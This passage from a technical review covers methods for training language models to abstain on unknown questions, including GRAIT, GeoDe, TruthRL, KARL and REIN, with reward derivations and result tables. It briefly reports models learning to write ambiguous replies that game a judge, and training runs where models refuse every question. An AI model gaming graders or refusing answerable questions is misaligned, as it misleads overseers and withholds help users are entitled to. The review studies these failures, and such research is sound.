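with T set to 0.05. Refusals that affect unknown questions much more than known ones get more weight. For the known part of the training set, the researchers choose the questions with the highest correctness, again at a ratio of one to four refusals.

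The table shows right and wrong answers in percent. *GRAIT* includes a new run of CRaFT, using LoRA for every test.

| Test and model | CRaFT: right / wrong | GRAIT: right / wrong | GRAIT without weights: right / wrong | THS: CRaFT / GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 43.5 / 27.1 | 42.8 / 26.5 | 12.5 / 20.1 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 50.4 / 6.9 | 49.6 / 7.0 | 34.0 / 36.4 |
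| ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 | 54.7 / 35.9 | 55.2 / 26.5 | 54.1 / 26.7 | 12.6 / 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 70.2 / 8.7 | 69.1 / 8.6 | 21.4 / 34.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 | 47.8 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 | 41.9 / 18.1 | 14.8 / 22.0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 | 57.8 / 27.7 | 55.3 / 18.3 | 54.3 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 18.5 |

GRAIT's best results are for Llama 2 on the two multiple-choice tests, where it gave over 9 fewer wrong answers per 100 and lost almost no right ones. On TriviaQA, GRAIT leads only when compared with the new run of CRaFT. The original CRaFT, which updated all of the model's weights, scored 23.3 for Llama 2 and 21.5 for Llama 3, both higher than GRAIT's scores.

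The weights, the part of the method meant to limit excessive abstention, recovered only 0.7 to 1.7 right answers per 100 in these tests. The choice of known examples had a much larger effect. When the researchers picked them at random for Llama 3 on MMLU, right answers rose from 50.4% to 61.4%, but wrong answers tripled to 20.5% and THS fell from 36.4 to 20.0. This THS was no better than with plain labels, so selecting refusals by gradient was not enough by itself.

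This experiment also suggests that static conflict has the opposite effect to the one Zhu and colleagues proposed. With random known examples, the two classes overlapped more and the model abstained less. According to *GRAIT*, similar questions with different labels make it harder for the model to learn to refuse. That would also explain why training with CRaFT, which separates the classes more cleanly, led to more abstention than training with plain labels.

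*GRAIT* states that its method can reduce excessive abstention but not eliminate it. The examples that most encouraged abstention on unknown questions also tended to encourage it on known ones, with a correlation of 0.886 between the two effects. Selecting better examples can exploit only the small difference between them.

### Labels from the model's internal representations

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen derive the training label from the model's internals. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. They argue that a lucky guess or a badly formatted answer can get a question mislabeled, most often in what they call the gray zone, near the boundary of what the model knows.

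Their method, GeoDe, uses 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer will be right. If **x** is the list of activations at the last token of the question, the probe learns weights **w** and a constant b, and its boundary is the surface where **w** · **x** + b = 0. A question's signed distance from that boundary is

$$d(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

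A positive distance means the probe predicts a right answer. The researchers compute this distance for the remaining TriviaQA training questions and keep the quarter farthest from the boundary on either side. Questions on the positive side keep their reference answers, and those on the negative side get "I don't know". A second version reads the activations after the model has written its answer.

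They report three F1 scores. The answering score is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of initially known questions that the tuned model still answers correctly. The abstention score is the harmonic mean of the share of refusals that were to unknown questions and the share of unknown questions that the model declined. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of these two scores. The table shows reliability for the version that reads the question. The R-Tuning baseline again uses refusals as targets, and probe tuning uses the probe's labels without discarding the gray zone. SciQ contains science exam questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4.

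| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3, probe tuning | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3, probe tuning | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe scores highest in every column, mostly by a few points. On TriviaQA, the answering and abstaining scores both rose for both models, so neither gain came at the expense of the other. But the paper does not give the numbers of right and wrong answers for these tests, and a model that had been abstaining far too often could raise both scores just by abstaining less.

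The paper does report the rates of right and wrong answers for a test in which Qwen3 answered questions using supplied documents. When the documents contained the answer and no distracting passages, R-Tuning got 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong. The two versions of GeoDe got 51.5% and 55.8% right, and both got 9.2% wrong. Compared with R-Tuning, their drop in right answers was larger than their drop in wrong ones. With distracting passages added, the GeoDe version that reads the answer did better than R-Tuning, with 53.4% right and 13.0% wrong against 50.4% and 15.3%.

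The best evidence that the gray zone does harm comes from training on different quarters of the data. On TriviaQA, Qwen3's reliability was 73.2 after training on the quarter nearest the boundary, 74.6 after a middle quarter and 77.6 after the farthest. Each quarter had the same number of questions, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Near the boundary, the probe was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would be right.

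An and colleagues found that a simpler filter worked nearly as well. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions with all ten right or all ten wrong. With this filter, Qwen3 scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 77.6 for the question-based probe and 75.6 for the answer-based probe. The probe's main advantage may be that it needs far fewer samples. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) also removes the need for reference answers. It ranks questions by the average log-probability the untrained model gives to the tokens of its own answer, and trains the model to say "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked ones. According to the paper's title, such signals perform comparably to labelled data.

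An and colleagues also varied the proportion of refusals, which Zhu and colleagues had kept fixed. They trained on 20,000 examples each time. As the share of examples that kept their answers rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones, especially on TriviaQA and SciQ. A developer can therefore make a model less cautious by including fewer refusals, without improving any labels. An and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot eliminate both excessive abstention and hallucination.

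## Estimating the boundary during reinforcement learning

Labels made before training go out of date if training changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues tried to predict which unknown questions a model was about to learn. A view that became prominent in 2026 is that this prediction is unnecessary, because during reinforcement learning the model already answers each training question several times, and those answers show what it can currently answer.

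In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how far the boundary can move. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, rewarding only right answers, and the share of new questions it answered correctly rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Whether old labels become wrong depends on the accuracy required to count a question as known. If a question's expected accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its label changes from unknown to known under a threshold of 0.5, but remains known under a threshold of 0.1.

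### Scoring answers against each other

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of G answers to one question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question: two right, five wrong and one abstention. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of answer is from the group average, before dividing by the standard deviation.

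| Reward: right / abstention / wrong | Average | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.375 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

With the first reward, training discourages the abstention exactly as much as a wrong answer, and models trained this way nearly stop abstaining. *BAPO* (2026) reports the same result for a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers. With the second reward, training reinforces the abstention, but less than the right answers.

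If a wrong answer carries a penalty of L, an abstention scores above the group average whenever the share of attempts that are right is below L/(1 + L). This is the break-even rule, with p estimated from the current group. Training with a reward that penalises wrong answers therefore already re-estimates the boundary at every step, without labelling questions as known or unknown.

A group whose rewards are all equal gives the model no training signal. If each answer is right with probability p and the model never abstains, the chance that a group of n contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this formula to find where training is most informative. With eight answers, the chance is about 83% when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and it falls for harder questions (p below 0.2) and easier ones (p above 0.8).

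### TruthRL and the three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, Meta and the University of Washington, used the second reward in the table, which Xu and colleagues had tried as a baseline with PPO. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. The table gives average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

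| Model and setting | Prompting | Reward: right +1, all else −1 | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, own knowledge | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, own knowledge | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

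When Llama answered from its own knowledge, training led to 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than prompting did, and only about one fewer right answer. The loss of right answers is larger in comparison with the model trained on the two-valued reward, because that comparison includes the additional questions the same training could have taught Llama to answer.

Wei and colleagues also found that the share of abstentions rose during training in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with an abstention and at least one right answer. They describe the second kind of group as penalising abstention, but it does so only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which happens more often as the model improves. The example above is a group of this kind that reinforces abstention.

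They then tested whether fixed labels would help, using the 256-sample labels from their R-Tuning baseline. On questions labelled unknown, an abstention earned +1 and any other reply earned −1, even if it was right. With documents, Llama's right answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%, and its wrong answers hardly changed. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge boundary moved.

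The arithmetic supports them, because in a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as 0 and −1 after dividing by the standard deviation. The labels could therefore change the training only when the model correctly answered a question marked unknown, and then they penalized the correct answer. However, a loss of two points could also be due to chance.

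The reward for abstaining can be adjusted to suit the user. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being right, is above (1 + a)/2. On CRAG with documents, Llama trained with a = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Wei and colleagues recommend a = 0, which gave the highest score when they subtracted wrong answers from right ones. That score, like the reward with a = 0, favors answering when p is above 1/2. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained with a = 0.5 scores about 51.6, compared with about 49.2 for the model trained with a = 0.

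### When a penalty for errors leads to silence

Gao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found that the three-valued reward could make a model stop answering. They sampled a group of eight responses to each question from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of those that could affect abstention. Early in training, such groups push the model towards abstaining before it has found many right answers. In the worst run, which used the smallest of three batch sizes (64), the model soon declined every question. All its rewards were then equal, so it could no longer learn. They call this the "abstention trap".

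The division by the standard deviation makes the push stronger. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, also from Tsinghua, considered a group with k abstentions worth 0 and G − k wrong answers worth −λ, where λ is the penalty for an error. Their advantages are

$$A_{\text{abstain}}=+\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

The penalty λ cancels out, so in a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether λ is 0.1 or 10. In the earlier example, where the group included two right answers, the abstention's advantage was +0.44.

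A penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer should make a model answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 9%. Yet in training with standard GRPO, the search agents in *EchoSpec* were declining 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang, Zeng and Li subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty affects training again. *KARL* keeps the division but changes the rewards.

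### KARL: rewards that depend on the group

KARL samples eight answers to each question and treats the question as solvable if any of them is right. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For an abstention, it is −1 if the question is solvable and +1 if it is not.

After the division by the standard deviation, KARL gives groups with a right answer the same advantages as a reward for right answers only, and all other groups the same advantages as the three-valued reward. It therefore differs from TruthRL only in groups that contain both a right answer and an abstention. In the worked example, the abstention's advantage would change from +0.44 under TruthRL to −0.58 under KARL.

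This reward alone doesn't remove the early push towards silence, since it still reinforces abstention in groups with no right answer. Gao and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages:

1. **Exploration.** Half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with no right answer have no effect. The other half use the KARL reward, which keeps some abstention alive.
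2. **Calibration.** All questions use the KARL reward, so that errors the model still makes become abstentions.

They trained on 19,200 Natural Questions examples in one pass and split the steps equally between the stages. A simple text match first identified the abstentions, then Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged whether the other answers were right. When a judge had sorted all three kinds of reply (right, wrong and uncertain), the models had learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't.

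The baselines included R-Tuning with refusals as targets and a version of RLKF that uses DPO. The table compares KARL with prompting and the two simpler rewards by their percentages of right and wrong answers. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the models trained only on Natural Questions.

| Test and model | Prompting | Right answers only | Three-valued reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
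| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ, Llama 3.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 | 81.7 / 18.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 | 23.0 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 |
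| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 | 49.7 / 33.3 | 64.2 / 35.8 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 |
| BioASQ, Qwen2.5 | 43.2 / 35.0 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 | 88.0 / 11.1 | 87.6 / 12.4 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 |

KARL gave at most 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions than prompting did, and it gave fewer wrong ones in every test. It always gave more right and more wrong answers than the three-valued reward did. With L = 1, KARL scores higher than the three-valued reward in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scores 2.1 and the three-valued reward 6.8. Gao and colleagues, who use the same reliability formula as Xu and colleagues, claim that KARL has the highest reliability score in every test, but on ARC-Challenge with Qwen it scored 89.4 and the three-valued reward 91.1.

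The three-valued baseline also did worse here than in the original work. On Natural Questions, without documents, the share of right answers from Wei and colleagues' Llama barely changed (43.9% before training, 43.8% after), although it also gave more wrong answers than Gao and colleagues' version. A three-valued reward therefore doesn't necessarily reduce right answers by much. The two teams used different training questions and prompts, so part of KARL's lead may come from how the baseline was set up.

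KARL's gains also seem to come more from the exploration stage than from the re-estimated boundary. Llama trained with the KARL reward from the start got 36.0% of Natural Questions right and 14.0% wrong, close to the three-valued result. Exploration alone gave 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong, so calibration removed right answers as well as errors. Training only on right answers in the first stage made the model stop abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

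### REIN: checking the reasoning first

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to models that reason before they answer. The team is from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, Fudan and Hong Kong Polytechnic University. They distinguish mistakes in reasoning, which another attempt might avoid, from missing knowledge, which more reasoning can't supply. Their model writes out its reasoning, then a reflection on whether its draft answer is reliable, and then a final answer or "I don't know".

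During training, the model writes 16 of these replies to each question. If a program finds that at least one final answer is correct, the question counts as within the boundary. The abstention part of the reward then gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an abstention. If no answer is right, it gives +1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Other parts reward correct answers, correct reflections and the required format.

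On a question within the boundary, this part of the reward makes abstaining worse than being wrong. The weights are 8 for correctness and 4 for abstention. If correctness earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and we ignore the other parts of the reward, a right answer is worth 12, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −4. In the example group of eight, the average would be 2.5, so the abstention would fall 6.5 below average and each wrong answer 2.5 below.

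Huang and colleagues trained only on GSM8K word problems. They first told the model that it could say "I don't know", then removed the hint and kept the reward. They tested on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH), ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions. These figures are averages over the four test sets, in percent. The last column includes a few invalid replies.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
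|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 64.9 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary GRPO | 70.7 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-valued reward | 67.4 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, REIN | 71.5 | 18.9 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 64.6 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary GRPO | 70.4 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-valued reward | 68.6 | 26.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REIN | 71.9 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

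REIN gave the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones among these methods. Its headline result is a 58% to 72% drop in a "hallucination proxy", which measures only the share of wrong draft answers that the model accepted on reflection. The tests on a DeepSeek model are harder to trust because its scores before training are identical to Llama's.

A test on GSM8K with Qwen separates the effects of the boundary rule and reflection. With ordinary GRPO, the model got 84.6% right and 15.2% wrong. With only the abstention reward added, it got 84.3% right and 9.2% wrong, so it replaced about six wrong answers per 100 with abstentions and lost almost no right ones. This is good evidence for the boundary rule on the task used in training, though the test did not compare it with a three-valued reward in the same format.

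### How many samples make a question known

Huang and colleagues caution that their boundary depends on the current model, the group size and decoding settings such as the sampling temperature, and they do not treat it as proof that knowledge is present or absent. KARL's rule has the same weakness, because one right answer in a group is enough to count a question as known. The table shows how often a group would contain at least one right answer if each answer had the same independent chance of being right and the model never abstained.

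| Chance that one answer is right | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With a small group of sampled answers, some questions are labeled known because of a lucky guess, and others are labeled unknown even though the model often answers them correctly. A larger group makes the labels more stable, but they then measure only whether the model can ever produce the right answer, and almost every question counts as known.

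The uncertainty is also lopsided. If none of K answers is right, then with 95% confidence the chance p of a right answer is at most

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/K},$$

which is 31% for 8 samples, 17% for 16 and 4.6% for 64. One right answer in 16 establishes much less. By the same kind of calculation, it shows only that p is above about 0.3%.

An occasional wrong label matters less here than in a fixed training set, since the model learns from the average over many questions. But group size also sets how cautious that average is. Suppose every other answer in a KARL group is an attempt. An abstention earns +1 only if the other G − 1 answers are all wrong, and an attempt earns +1 only if it is right. Attempting therefore pays when

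$$p>(1-p)^{G-1}.$$

The cut-off is about 0.32 for four samples, 0.20 for eight and 0.13 for sixteen, though dividing by the standard deviation raises it slightly. By the break-even rule, the cut-off for eight samples suits a user for whom a wrong answer does about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who enlarges the group to get better estimates also lowers the cut-off, so the reward allows more guessing.

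The cut-off also rises as the model abstains more. If only one of the other seven answers is an attempt, the cut-off is 0.5, and if none is, abstaining is always the better choice. This may be why the KARL reward led to so much abstention without an exploration stage.

Experiments only partly support this. With groups of four, KARL declined more than half of the Natural Questions and got 32.2% right. With groups of eight, it declined 40.6% and got 42.7% right. Gao and colleagues explain that small groups often contain no right answer to a question the model can solve, so the question is marked as unknown. Groups of sixteen should have led the model to decline even fewer questions, but it declined 42.2%.

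In *REIN*, models trained with larger groups abstained slightly more. As the group grew from 4 to 16, the share of questions answered fell from 95.8% to 93.8% on GSM8K and from 85.4% to 82.7% on MATH, while precision rose on both. This is possibly because the models rarely abstain at first, and a larger group is more likely to contain an abstention that training can reinforce. The MATH trend is small relative to the noise, since the share answered for the same setting is 83.5% in the main results.

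It would be harder to tell which multiple-choice questions a model knows, because guessing alone would make most of them count as known, as with the Absolute labels in *Alignment for Honesty*. On a yes-or-no question, sixteen guesses would almost never all be wrong. Both teams avoided this problem by training on open-ended questions and using the other formats only for testing.

Huang and colleagues compared REIN's abstentions with a stricter test, which counted a question as beyond the model if none of 64 samples was right. Between 78% and 83% of the abstentions were on such questions, and the model abstained on 66% to 73% of them. If the samples came from the trained model, the first figure is partly circular, because a model that always declines a question never answers it correctly. On StrategyQA, the figures imply that about 10% of questions had no right answer in 64 samples. Since a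 guess is right half the time, the model must have repeatedly given wrong answers or abstained on those questions, rather than had bad luck.

The choice of training questions can matter more than the number of samples. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that Llama answered correctly about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a right answer and the model got almost no practice abstaining. It then declined 0.5% of the questions in Natural Questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions it answered correctly about 10% of the time gave almost the same result as the standard mixture, with 43.0% right and 18.4% wrong.

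## Whether right answers show that a model knows

KARL and REIN treat a question as known if the model answers it correctly at least once in a group of samples, while the Idk dataset requires ten right answers out of ten. All the methods so far infer what a model knows mainly from its answers, but they differ in which pattern of answers counts as knowledge.

### Ten answers under each rule

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Three replies give the right answer, A, four give a wrong answer, B, and three give another wrong answer, C. The expected accuracy is 0.3. The table shows how each method would treat this question and two others, one where the model always answers B and one where it answers A nine times and B once.

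| Method | A 3, B 4, C 3 | B 10 | A 9, B 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | answer | decline | answer |
| Idk dataset | decline | decline | decline |
| Multisample | 3 answers, 7 refusals | 10 refusals | 9 answers, 1 refusal |
| R-Tuning | probably "unsure" | "unsure" | probably "sure" |
| R-Tuning-U | entropy 1.09 | entropy 0 | entropy 0.33 |
| RLKF, with reference answers | right over wrong | refusal over wrong | right over wrong |
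| RLKF, without them | refusal over answer | answer over refusal | answer over refusal |

R-Tuning's label depends on a single reply at temperature 0. For the first question that reply would probably be B, the most common answer, so the question would go into the uncertain set. R-Tuning-U uses all ten replies:

$$u=-(0.3\ln 0.3+0.4\ln 0.4+0.3\ln 0.3)\approx 1.09.$$

This entropy is almost the maximum for three different answers, but the label also depends on the other training questions, because R-Tuning-U marks the half with the highest entropy as uncertain. The same ten replies could count as certain in a hard dataset and uncertain in an easy one.

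Without reference answers, RLKF teaches the model to abstain on the first question, because no answer makes up more than half of the samples.

The two rules that use only agreement, R-Tuning-U and RLKF without reference answers, wrongly treat the question that always gets B as the best known of the three.

By the break-even rule, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right is worth giving if the harm of a wrong answer is less than 0.43 times the benefit of a right one. So Absolute and the Idk dataset could both be correct about the first question, for different users. But the calculation assumes the user receives a random sample. At temperature 0, the untrained model would probably give B every time, so its chance of being right on this question would be 0.

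Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model answers a question correctly. If three of the ten answers are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing a test that requires all ten answers to be right.

### Raising the threshold

To test how the threshold for labelling a question known affects a model, Cheng and colleagues built ten versions of the Idk dataset, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 7B on them. As the threshold rose, the model gave fewer right answers and declined more questions labelled unknown. The truthful rate, which adds these two shares, kept rising. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high threshold helps the model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

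That conclusion depends on how Cheng and colleagues labelled the test questions. They write in their appendix that the 11,313 test questions are part of the Idk dataset, and in their method section that each threshold produces a different Idk dataset. The test labels therefore seem to have changed with the threshold, although they never state this outright.

If the labels did move, part of the rise follows from the definition. Let R be the share of questions answered correctly, and D(τ) the share that the model declines and that have an expected accuracy below the threshold τ. The truthful rate is

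$$T(\tau)=R+D(\tau).$$

If τ rises while the model's replies stay fixed, R stays the same, because a right answer earns credit whatever the label. D can grow but not fall, because some refusals that counted as needless may now count as correct. The truthful rate therefore rises or stays level, even though the model hasn't changed.

The most extreme case is the all-refusal dataset from Cheng and colleagues' instruction-relabelling experiment, which they describe as having a threshold of 1.1. Under those labels, which treat every question as unknown, the supervised model's truthful rate would rise from 74.75% to 94% with the same replies, and a model that never answered anything would score 100%.

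If the test labels instead stayed at 1.0 throughout, the comparison has a different flaw, because only a model trained at 1.0 would have learned the exact rule used to grade it.

The appendix also reports F1 scores for declining and for answering. As the threshold rose, the score for declining rose and the score for answering fell. Changing the proportions of the labels alone would produce the same pattern. If a share u of the questions is labeled unknown and a model declines the same share at random, its F1 score is u for declining and 1 − u for answering.

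For DPO, the paper reports a best truthful rate of 74.28% at a threshold of 0.5 and 77.89% at 1.0. The gap is small enough that the change in labels could explain it. Without the added supervised loss, the lower threshold did better because the model trained at 1.0 sometimes garbled its refusals.

The fall in right answers doesn't depend on the test labels, so the experiment shows that a higher threshold makes a model more cautious. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off with Absolute, and they scored each model against the original model's replies instead of thresholded labels. Neither experiment shows that a higher threshold makes a model a better judge of its own knowledge.

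### Guesses and marking errors

The most obvious objection to using right answers as evidence of knowledge is that a model can guess correctly by luck. Asking the same question many times and requiring a high share of right answers is a good defence if the guesses are random. On a question with four options, a model that guesses randomly has an 8% chance of being right in at least five of ten attempts, and about a one in a million chance of being right in all ten.

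But a model's guesses may not be random, since Kang and colleagues found that models fall back on a habitual "blind guess" for unfamiliar questions. If a model chose option B whenever it didn't know the answer, it would be right ten times out of ten on about a quarter of those questions, which would then count as known under even the strictest threshold. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this habit. On open questions, a habit such as always naming a country's largest city is harder to detect.

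The program that marks the answers can also be wrong. The usual check, string matching against the reference answer, agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and, according to Cheng and colleagues, more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions. These rates may be good enough for an average score, but a marking error matters more when a label depends on one reply in ten.

Suppose the program wrongly rejects 5% of right replies, independently. A question that the model always answers correctly would then fail the all-ten test 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If the program wrongly accepts 5% of wrong replies, a question that the model never gets right would also pass a threshold of 0.1 40% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would almost never produce either mistake. In practice, marking errors tend to repeat because a model often uses the same unexpected wording each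 time, and no threshold corrects for repeated errors.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by having ChatGPT extract a short answer from each reply and compare it with the reference answer. Marking then depends less on exact wording, but this doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. One TriviaQA item asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark and gives "True" as the answer. Llama-2-Chat 13B replied "False" at temperature 0, and in three further samples it denied the claim or said there was no evidence for it. Yang and colleagues call the reference answer controversial because no conclusive evidence supports either side.

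After training, the model's response began with an apology for being unable to answer, then stated that there was no record of Edison being afraid of the dark. The researchers present this as a sign of flexibility. It could equally be the model's old answer with an apology in front, in which case the refusal is little evidence of what the model knows.

### False beliefs and changes of wording

A model can also be consistently wrong. Yang and colleagues distinguish world knowledge, the facts people generally accept, from model knowledge, whatever a particular model has learned. A model trained on texts naming Abraham Lincoln as the first US president would have false model knowledge. If it repeated the claim, they would call the answer a faithful hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. They call a hallucination unfaithful when the model makes something up.

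Labels that rely on reference answers treat both kinds of hallucination alike. That suits a user who wants fewer errors, for whom a refusal is better than either kind, but not a researcher who wants the model to report its own beliefs. Yang and colleagues think that fixing faithful hallucinations requires either outside sources or editing the model's knowledge.

A separate problem is that rephrasing a question can make a model miss an answer it would otherwise give, as Yang and colleagues note. Changing the instructions can have the same effect. When the researchers added a sentence permitting Llama-2-Chat 13B to decline, its accuracy on the 1,000 questions it had previously answered correctly fell to 96.8%, and it declined 1.5% of them.

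Their practical reply to the objection is that a model should decline any question it can't answer correctly as asked. On this view, the label is a prediction of performance rather than a claim about knowledge. The prediction is most useful if the labelling prompts resemble the ones users will write, and sampling the same prompt ten times doesn't test that. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to testing it by using ten prompts for each question, with different worked examples in each prompt.

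### Knowledge that the answers don't reveal

The practical reply sets aside knowledge that a model has but fails to express. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this hidden knowledge and defines it in a testable way. Researchers score right and wrong answers to a question, and measure knowledge as the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal state ranks the answers more accurately than any score computed from its outputs, such as the probability it gives to an answer's tokens.

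In the ten-sample example, the pairs are A with B and A with C. A score based on how often the model gave each answer puts A below B and level with C, so it ranks neither pair correctly. If an internal score put A above both, the model would have hidden knowledge of the answer, even though the Idk dataset would train it to decline to answer.

In the three language models tested, internal scores measured more knowledge than any external score. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). This is direct evidence that labels based on answers miss some of what a model has stored.

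This evidence is a limited guide to abstention. A model may rank a right answer above a wrong one without being able to produce it, because ranking is easier. An internal scorer trained on marked answers may also pick up information that the model doesn't use when it writes. Yang and Jia's probe, trained on other datasets, was poor at separating models' own right and wrong answers, so such a scorer may not work well on new kinds of question.

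Hidden knowledge also helps a user only if the system can turn it into an answer. A developer could sample many replies and choose among them by an internal score, much as best-of-10 uses a reward model, but this fails if none of the replies is right. Internal signals have also improved labelling only a little so far. In the 2026 experiments by An and colleagues, labels from a probe on Qwen3's activations were at best slightly better on TriviaQA than a simple filter based on ten sampled answers.

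### When the model has documents

Many systems first search for relevant passages and give them to the model with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then answer questions it couldn't answer alone, so labels made without passages no longer describe what the system can do. Misleading passages can also make the model fail on questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

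*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, ACL 2025) defines one boundary around the questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge and another around those whose retrieved passages contain the answer. The model should abstain only when a question lies outside both.

To place a question, they sample ten answers without passages and require all ten to be right. GPT-4o then judges whether any of the three retrieved passages contains or directly implies the reference answer. This gives four categories, each with its own preference pairs:

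| Source of the answer | Chosen reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | reference answer | refusal |
| Model only | reference answer | refusal; wrong answer given with the passages |
| Passages only | reference answer | refusal; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
| Neither | refusal | wrong answers given with and without the passages; reference answer |

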